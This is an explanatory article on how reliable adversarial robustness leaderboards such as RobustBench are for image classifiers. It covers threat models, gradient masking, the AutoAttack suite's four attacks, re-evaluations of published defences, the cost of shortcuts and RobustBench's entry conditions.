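# How reliable are standardised leaderboards of adversarial robustness?

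## What robustness leaderboards measure, and why the field built them

An adversarial robustness leaderboard is a public ranking of neural networks by how often they still answer correctly when someone alters their inputs to cause mistakes. The main one for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, is RobustBench, introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020). They test the models that enter with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack and rank them by the share of test images on which the attacks fail.

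Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. They raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

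The changes are harmful because of their direction. A single linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 of the pixel range, the sum changes as much as it would if one value with an average weight moved by 96 times its full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

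### Threat model, budget and the two accuracies

Measuring this requires a threat model, which is a statement of what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the network.

A classifier $f$ predicts a label for an image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to $x$, and the threat model fixes the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. In the most common version (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), $\Delta$ contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, RobustBench sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255. A second version (the $\ell_2$ norm) limits the overall length of $\delta$ instead, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In either case, the budget should be small enough that the correct label stays the same.

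A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and how any defence works. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, but may be able to query the network and see its outputs. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, over $n$ test images, is

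$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c} f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the model gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. The minimum means that an image counts only if the model is right for every allowed change. Since the allowed changes include making no change, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In this formula, robust accuracy depends only on the model, the test set and the threat model. The number on a leaderboard also depends on an attack, which is the source of most of the possible errors in that number.

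### An attack bounds the number from above

Suppose a model is tested on ten images. It misclassifies one of them unaltered, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack then finds adversarial versions of three others, leaving six correct and a reported robust accuracy of 60%. Anyone can verify the three successes by running the altered images through the model. The attack's failure on the other six doesn't prove the model is robust on them, because a better attack might have succeeded. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%.

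A second attack breaks images 6 and 7 but misses 8 and 9. Alone, it would have given a bound of 70%. Together, the two attacks have broken images 6 to 9, which lowers the bound to 50%. Adding more attacks can lower the bound further but never raise it. Averaging the two results would instead give 65%, which is already known to be too high. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging over attacks in this way.

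A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the model's answer, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a certification method succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3, robust accuracy is at least 30%. The true figure is then between 30% and 50%, because images 4 and 5 remain undecided.

Real evaluations sometimes give both figures. In RobustML, a public list of defences and their claimed accuracies, the entry for one network trained to be provably robust lists 73.4% accuracy under attack and 69.3% certified accuracy on 1,000 images of clothing, which leaves only 41 images in doubt. But Croce and colleagues note that certified accuracy is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification, so RobustBench measures only the upper bound, accuracy under attack.

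Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of networks of useful size. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so one image can have up to around $10^{3780}$ allowed variants. Exact methods avoid listing them by analysing which units inside the network switch on and off, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit. Croce and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Researchers therefore attack the networks and publish the results as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

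### PGD and adversarial training

How close the bound comes to the truth depends on how well the attack searches. Goodfellow and colleagues searched in one step. They computed the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of its error) with respect to the image, and moved every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

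$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. The attacker repeats the gradient step and projection from the new point.

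Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this attack one half of a training method. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss small. They picked weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the trainer's is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. This is called adversarial training, and variants of it still held the top places on RobustBench when Croce and colleagues analysed the entries.

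The resulting CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so the same model's score varied by about ten points depending on the attack. Attacks made without access to the weights were weaker. When seven-step PGD was run on a separately trained copy and the resulting images were transferred to the target, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had been trained only on clean images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the score with no attack. Testing this model with transfer attacks alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by 14 to 36 points relative to the same attack with full access.

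Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD was strong enough to serve as the standard attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are a useful guide to finding adversarial examples.

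### Gradient masking and the 2018 re-evaluation

Many defences make a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all and misses those examples, so measured accuracy stays high and the model looks robust.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured how common masked gradients were among the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part.

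Thermometer encoding shows how the masking arose. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient vanishes. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the network forward but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which made the gradient slightly wrong but still adequate. Against defences that randomise the input or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

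| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in its own evaluation | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations, strongest variant | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
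| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Budgets differ between rows, so only figures within the same row are comparable, except that the first and fifth rows share a dataset and a budget and can be compared with each other. In the published figures for those two rows, thermometer encoding beat plain adversarial training by 34 points, but in the re-test it lost by 17. A leaderboard built from the published figures would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

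Some of the original evaluations were clearly weak. One team had tested a randomised network with a single gradient step. Another had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried out an attack of that kind. Carelessness was only part of the problem. A defence fails if a single attack works, so its evaluation has to rule out every attack, and researchers testing their own defence have little reason to keep looking after a good result. Defences at other conferences failed too. In a 2019 keynote, Carlini went through six venues from 2016 to 2018 and marked the defences at four of them as broken, those at ICLR 2018 as mostly broken and those at NeurIPS 2018 as partly broken.

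### Public challenges and a list of claims

One response was to invite outsiders to attack a model. In *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the architecture and training code of an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, kept its weights secret, and let anyone submit altered test images. They ran a parallel contest for photographs, *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017). They later released the weights for both contests and opened a second ranking for white-box attacks. The digits contest took submissions until May 2022.

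Its white-box table shows an upper bound on robust accuracy falling while the network's weights stayed fixed. When the table opened in November 2017, it listed an accuracy of 96.4% under a one-step attack, 92.5% under a single run of 100-step PGD, and 89.6% under the same PGD attack with 50 random restarts. By early 2019 a submission had lowered the figure to 88.06%, and the strongest attack, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. That last drop, over two and a half years, amounts to six images out of 10,000. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the network's true robust accuracy is close to 88%. It also suggests that the conjecture about PGD was nearly right for this model, provided that PGD is run with random restarts.

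The format does not scale. It took years of volunteer effort to evaluate one network per dataset, and a ranking of defences requires testing many networks under the same attack. Two contests at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, tested many defences against attacks. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, written by the organisers of the second contest, notes that a model may seem robust only because the attacks on it fail. Croce and colleagues point out that both contests had a closing date, so they could record the best defences only as of that date.

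RobustML aimed for breadth. It listed open-source defences with their dataset, threat model, clean accuracy and claimed robust accuracy, and left a column for third-party analyses. Its accompanying software was meant to make claims specific enough for others to test, which was an advance on papers that never stated a budget. However, RobustML did not run attacks itself. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, its list of preprints includes a claim of 88.41%, while its list of published work gives adversarial training 46%. A reader can't tell from these figures whether the first defence was better or its test was weaker. A weaker test seems far more likely, given that the top RobustBench entry in spring 2021 reached 66.56%. The site depended on volunteers to supply the missing attacks, and Croce and colleagues found that they did so too rarely for it to remain a full picture of the field.

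### The case for a standard test, and the case against

This history supports running one fixed suite on every model. Two models can be compared when they are tested on the same images, with the same budget and the same attacks. Authors no longer choose the step size or the number of restarts, choices that led to many weak evaluations. The people who run the leaderboard can also repeat the test themselves. According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported for almost all the models they tried, so the ranking gave even inexpert readers a more accurate picture than they could get by reading the papers carefully.

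A standard test does not guarantee that researchers will use it well. *Yet Another Broken Defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes a top conference accepting a paper with impossible claims, a year after the same thing happened there. After the defence was repaired, changing one line of code broke it for the third time.

The objection to standardisation is that people can fit their models to a fixed test. This has happened with simpler tests. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle only those examples and had no robustness to PGD. Thermometer encoding reached its 80% against the same attack used to train it. Fitting to the test doesn't require bad faith. A researcher who tries twenty designs and publishes the highest-scoring one is selecting for robustness and, just as effectively, for whatever makes the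 suite's attacks fail.

Athalye and colleagues therefore asked for a final attack designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works, and compared this to evaluating a model on held-out test data. By that comparison, a public attack suite is like test data that everyone has already seen. The suite also has to finish in a reasonable time, while a real attacker can take longer. Croce and colleagues accept this criticism. They restrict which kinds of model may enter, invite attacks tailored to individual entries, and list the lowest accuracy found by any accepted evaluation beside the AutoAttack score.

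## Running the standard attack suite, AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack after finding two weaknesses in PGD as researchers usually ran it. Its results depended heavily on the step size they chose, and the gradients of its usual loss vanish on some models. Most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, so these weaknesses affected the published scores. AutoAttack runs four attacks of different kinds and has no settings for the user to choose. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

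The user supplies the model, the labelled images, the norm and the budget $\varepsilon$. The model has to accept pixel values between 0 and 1 and return logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. If the network expects pixels on another scale, the model has to convert them internally, because otherwise $\varepsilon$ refers to the wrong scale.

### APGD on the cross-entropy loss

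The first attack is Auto-PGD, or APGD, which takes 100 steps from one starting point. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. With a large fixed step, PGD keeps jumping over the best points. With a small one, it never gets far from where it started. APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Each step has two parts:

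$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x^{k})\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$, and $\Pi$ again moves the result back into the budget. The second line mixes three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are large. The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

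In a 100-step run, APGD reviews $\eta$ at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves $\eta$ if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left $\eta$ unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

With a budget of 8/255, $\eta$ starts at 16/255. If only 16 of the first 22 steps (73%) raise the loss, the search falls short of the 75% threshold and $\eta$ drops to 8/255. The second condition is for searches that cycle. The loss might repeatedly rise for three steps and fall back on the fourth, which satisfies the 75% rule without reaching a new maximum.

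Whenever APGD halves $\eta$, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps make the search more local, so the search should be centred on the best candidate. The review points are fixed fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also spends longer exploring with large steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. All the attacks used the same number of steps and restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six versions on 32 models. On average it lowered robust accuracy only slightly further, to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. PGD did better than APGD mainly on models where its largest step size, $2\varepsilon$, worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask their gradients,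 so that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search.

### Targeted APGD on the DLR loss

Choosing better step sizes doesn't help when the gradient is zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight on the correct class $y$ is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives it, and the weight on every other class is that class's probability. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. If it does, the sign of the gradient is also zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixels.

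A model can reach this state without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, who had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a million, the same attack gave 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step.

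The second attack in the suite therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, while $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so the loss is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so the loss stays the same in both cases. For example, suppose the top three logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. The DLR loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. After multiplication by 100 it is $-200/400$, which is still $-0.5$, but the probability of the correct class rises from roughly 87% to a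 number that the computer rounds to 1.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. The old denominator would then make the fraction equal −1 whatever the attacker did, so the loss would have no gradient. The new denominator includes the fourth-highest logit, so the targeted loss needs a dataset with at least four classes.

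APGD runs 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 in ImageNet.

Targeting one class at a time helps because an untargeted attack can keep pushing towards the closest rival class when a different one would be easier to reach. Croce and Hein compared a targeted attack on nine classes with five random restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted attack gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better than the targeted one, but Square Attack beat both.

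AutoAttack didn't always work this way. Its README file, in the copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, records that the developers replaced the untargeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB with targeted ones in August 2020. They wanted the suite to handle datasets with many classes and to run faster and more accurately. An AutoAttack score from before that month may therefore come from a weaker suite than a later score with the same label. A more expensive version, AutoAttack+, runs both kinds. (Later software releases have brought further differences in APGD itself.)

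### FAB: the smallest change that works

APGD looks for any adversarial example within the budget. The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the adversarial example closest to the original image, and AutoAttack then checks whether that example is within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

FAB treats the network as if it were linear near the current point $x$. The boundary between the correct class $c$ and a target class $t$ is then a flat surface, and its $\ell_\infty$ distance from $x$ is approximately

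$$\frac{|f_t(x)-f_c(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\rVert_1},$$

where $f_t$ and $f_c$ are the logits of the two classes. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. FAB computes the flat approximation of the boundary at the current point.
2. It finds two points on this surface, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, keeping pixel values legal in both cases.
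3. It moves to a weighted average of the two, and slightly beyond the surface. The second point pulls the search back towards the original image.
4. If the model misclassifies the new point, FAB records its distance from the original, moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original, and carries on from there.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the original image and its best adversarial example for a point closer to the boundary. Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction above by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the search. FAB reduced the robust accuracy of the network by Pang and colleagues to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

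The original version of FAB used the boundaries to all the other classes at once, so it had to compute a gradient for each class at every step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted version in AutoAttack uses one boundary at a time and runs 100 iterations for each of the same nine targets. Any misclassification counts as a success, even one into a class other than the target.

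FAB still depends on gradients, and it can fail completely. One defence in the 2020 tests, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so a flat approximation gives little information about where the boundary is. FAB didn't break any images, and robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%.

### Square Attack: random search

The last attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. It is a black-box attack that works by trial and error, using only the model's scores for each class.

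In the $\ell_\infty$ version, Square Attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the change inside the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. It keeps the new square only if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, then tries another. The search ends at the first misclassification or after 5,000 queries to the model.

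Andriushchenko and colleagues had two reasons for this design. Successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually change nearly every pixel by the full budget, so trying intermediate values wastes queries. Image classifiers also process pixels in small square patches, and square changes affect them strongly.

In AutoAttack, the squares first cover 80% of the image, about 29 by 29 pixels on CIFAR-10, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. Croce and Hein took this schedule from a 10,000-query attack without shortening it to fit AutoAttack's smaller query budget. The search therefore stops before the last two halvings, with squares of about 4 by 4 pixels instead of 2 by 2.

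Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks against the defence by Xiao and colleagues. The model's accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR loss, and 20.44% under Square Attack. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with 52.4% in the original paper. The standard settings still overstated the model's robustness by around ten points, since accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

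### Running the four in sequence

AutoAttack first removes the images that the model misclassifies without any alteration. It then attacks the rest using APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and runs each later attack only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail on it.

In RobustBench's README, Croce and colleagues give a small example that tests an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 test images. To save time, they run only APGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, with one start each.

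| Stage | Images attacked | Images broken | Still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 46 | 92% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 46 | 19 | 27 | 54% |
| APGD on DLR | 27 | 1 | 26 | 52% |

A simple PGD attack from another software library leaves 29 of the same 50 images correctly classified, or 58%. The stronger attacks therefore lower the bound by six points, or three images.

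The log can mislead someone who reads it as a comparison of attacks. APGD on DLR broke only one image, but it ran only on the 27 that had withstood the first attack. It might well have broken most of the 19 that the first attack broke. To compare attacks, the user has to choose AutoAttack's individual mode, which runs each attack on all the images.

On all 10,000 test images, this model scores 59.53% under the full suite. That is 7.5 points higher than the result on 50 images, even though the full suite is stronger. With 50 images and a true figure near 60%, the typical sampling error is about seven points, so this sample was a little harder than average. The PGD result of 58% is closer to the official score only by luck. A small sample can show that the code runs and that the attacks fool the model on some images, but it can't reproduce a leaderboard score.

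Run separately on the full test set, APGD on cross-entropy gives a robust accuracy of 61.74%, targeted APGD 59.54%, targeted FAB 60.12% and Square Attack 66.63%. Adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowers the score by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. On a conventional adversarially trained model like this one, targeted APGD alone gives almost the same score as the full suite, and the other attacks are a safeguard for models on which it fails.

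### The 2020 re-evaluation

To find out how often published scores were wrong, Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. They kept each paper's budget and used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. They used the same attack settings for every deterministic model.

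For 48 of the 49 deterministic models (those that always give the same output for the same input), AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the model's paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the paper had reported 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. That paper had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

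The developers kept adding models to a list in the README. Four CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 show the range. The first is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The second, by Wang and colleagues (2020), used extra training data and a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. The third, by Zhang and Wang (2019), was trained on attacks generated by scattering the network's internal features. The fourth is a defence by Jin and Rinard (2020). The figures for the first and third come from Croce and Hein's paper, and those for the second and fourth from the list on Ecosyste.ms.

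| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Wang and colleagues | 87.50% | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Jin and Rinard | 90.84% | 71.22% | 1.35% | 69.87 |

Jin and Rinard's model has the highest reported robustness of the four, and the plain adversarially trained network has the lowest. Under AutoAttack, the plain network comes second and Jin and Rinard's model comes last, with almost no robustness. A few papers had tested on part of the test set or on another copy of the model, which may explain small differences in the table but can't explain a gap of 24 or 70 points.

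The separate attack results show why the original paper overestimated the robustness of Zhang and Wang's model. APGD on cross-entropy left the model with 64.42% robust accuracy, higher than the paper's own figure, so better step sizes alone did not correct the estimate. Targeted APGD on DLR lowered it to 37.29%, so most of the correction came from changing the loss and aiming at specific classes.

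Targeted APGD was the most dependable single attack across all 49 models. The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 percentage points above that of the best attack on the same model. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Running several attacks sometimes helped even when none of them failed. On one model by Wang and Zhang, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under the full suite, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

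These comparisons show that AutoAttack was better than the tests in most papers, but not how close it came to the true robust accuracy, which can be checked for only a few models. One MNIST network was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so its score is too high by at most 0.64 points. In the public contest on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, years of attacks brought accuracy down to 88.00%. AutoAttack measured 88.50% on what appears to be the same network, since the 89.62% listed as its reported accuracy matches the contest's early PGD result. Half a point is a small error for an automatic test, but both networks classify digits, and the result for the defence by Xiao and colleagues shows that the error can be much larger on an unusual model.

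Croce and Hein also tested nine cases of randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. They averaged each gradient over 20 computations and left out FAB, because it returns points so close to the boundary that a small random change restores the correct label. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. AutoAttack has a version for such models, "rand", which runs only the two untargeted forms of APGD. The standard version gives much less trustworthy results on randomised models.

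Reporting improved once the suite was available. For several later models in the README list, the reported accuracy is identical to the AutoAttack figure (60.04% for one, 54.39% for another), presumably because their authors ran AutoAttack themselves. Since September 2021, the software has also printed a warning when the standard version may be unsuitable for a model.

### What a run costs, and what shortcuts do

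The cost depends on how many times the network has to process each image. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. For an image that withstands all four attacks, the settings add up to the following:

| Attack | Runs and length | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
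| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | about 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

That makes about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes, compared with 20 of each for 20-step PGD. Images that break early need far fewer passes, so the average is lower. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, estimate that the full suite takes about 100 times as much computation as 20-step PGD. More robust models take longer to test, because more of their images go through all four attacks. Models near the top of the leaderboard are also often very large, which makes each pass slower.

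Running a fast attack first is a safe way to save time. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that targeted APGD takes up the most time in the suite. Square Attack needs more passes by the count above, but it runs last, when few images are left to attack on weak models. The paper adds a quick search for small adversarial changes, limited to ten iterations, before the usual four attacks, which makes the suite up to twice as fast. Every image that the new attack misses still faces the other four, so the bound should be no weaker than before. The paper also tries replacing targeted APGD with the fast attack, but that version does not have this guarantee.

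Other researchers have proposed replacements for the whole suite. Gao and colleagues say that their attack gives comparable results in 3% of the time, partly because it ranks the target classes and tries only the most promising. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents a method that learns good starting directions for each model, drops images that look hard to attack, and uses the saved steps on the remaining images. Dropped images count as robust, so this helps only if the extra steps break more of the remaining images. The paper claims better results than AutoAttack with less computation, based on tests of 47 models. These methods may be good attacks, but their scores shouldn't be ranked alongside AutoAttack scores.

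The simplest shortcut is to test fewer images, which leaves each attack at full strength and adds only sampling error. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images at several budgets. At accuracies near 60%, this sample size gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is small enough to show how robustness changes with the budget, but too imprecise to rank a model on a leaderboard.

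Weakening the attacks, by contrast, can only raise the score. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested models on a single graphics card, omitting FAB, reducing the attack steps from 100 to 40, and using a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. According to Wang, the first two changes follow earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model then ranked first on CIFAR-10. The scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, which Wang attributes to borderline images that survive the shorter attack.

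That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. A sample of 2,500 images from a test set of 10,000 has a typical error of about 0.8 points at 70% accuracy. All the models were tested on the same images, so a slightly easy sample would have raised every score. The cuts to the attacks may have changed the scores by more than half a point or hardly at all. Leaving out FAB probably matters little for ordinary adversarially trained models, since FAB and two other attacks together broke only one extra image for Carmon and colleagues' model. Reducing the steps also changes the whole search, because a 40-step run of APGD first checks its step size at step 9 instead of step 22.

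Adding half a point to Carmon and colleagues' 59.53% would lift their model from 23rd place to 21st in a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list with entries up to February 2022. Wang argues that comparisons within the paper remain fair because every model faced the same settings. That holds if the shortened attacks miss about as many images on one model as on another. But the paper proposes a new kind of classifier whose output can jump abruptly and whose gradients, Wang says, are hard to use. Although Wang attacked it through smoother substitute models and with Square Attack, a shorter search could still easily miss more images on this classifier than on the conventional models it is compared with. Some of the reported improvements are as small as 0.4 points, so a difference of that kind could matter.

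## Admitting a model to RobustBench and reading its entry

AutoAttack relies mostly on gradients, and its standard version is meant for deterministic models. Some defences obscure gradients or randomise outputs without making the model any harder to fool. Croce and colleagues therefore admit only models on which they expect AutoAttack to work. They chose reliable scores over accepting every kind of defence.

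### Three conditions for entry

RobustBench requires a model's gradients with respect to the image to be non-zero in general, a condition that thermometer encoding fails. Of the attacks in the benchmark's fixed suite, only Square Attack still works on such a model, because it doesn't use gradients, and attacks of that kind tend to be weaker. Athalye and colleagues got round the encoding by replacing it with a smooth substitute, but somebody has to choose a substitute for each defence, so the method can't be part of a fixed suite. Croce and colleagues know of no defence that reaches competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so requiring non-zero gradients probably excludes little of value.

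The model's forward pass must be deterministic. If it is random, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way on the next. Averaging over many runs helps, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that it isn't always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because it is unclear whether an altered image should count as correct if the model labels it correctly on nine runs out of ten. This requirement excludes ME-Net, for example, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it.

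It also excludes randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. This is a bigger loss, because smoothing comes with a proof of robustness that holds with high probability. In RobustBench's README, Croce and colleagues complain that defences outside their conditions seldom improve robustness much. They exempt methods with provable guarantees from this criticism but not from the conditions, so a smoothed model still can't enter, though a deterministic model with a proof can.

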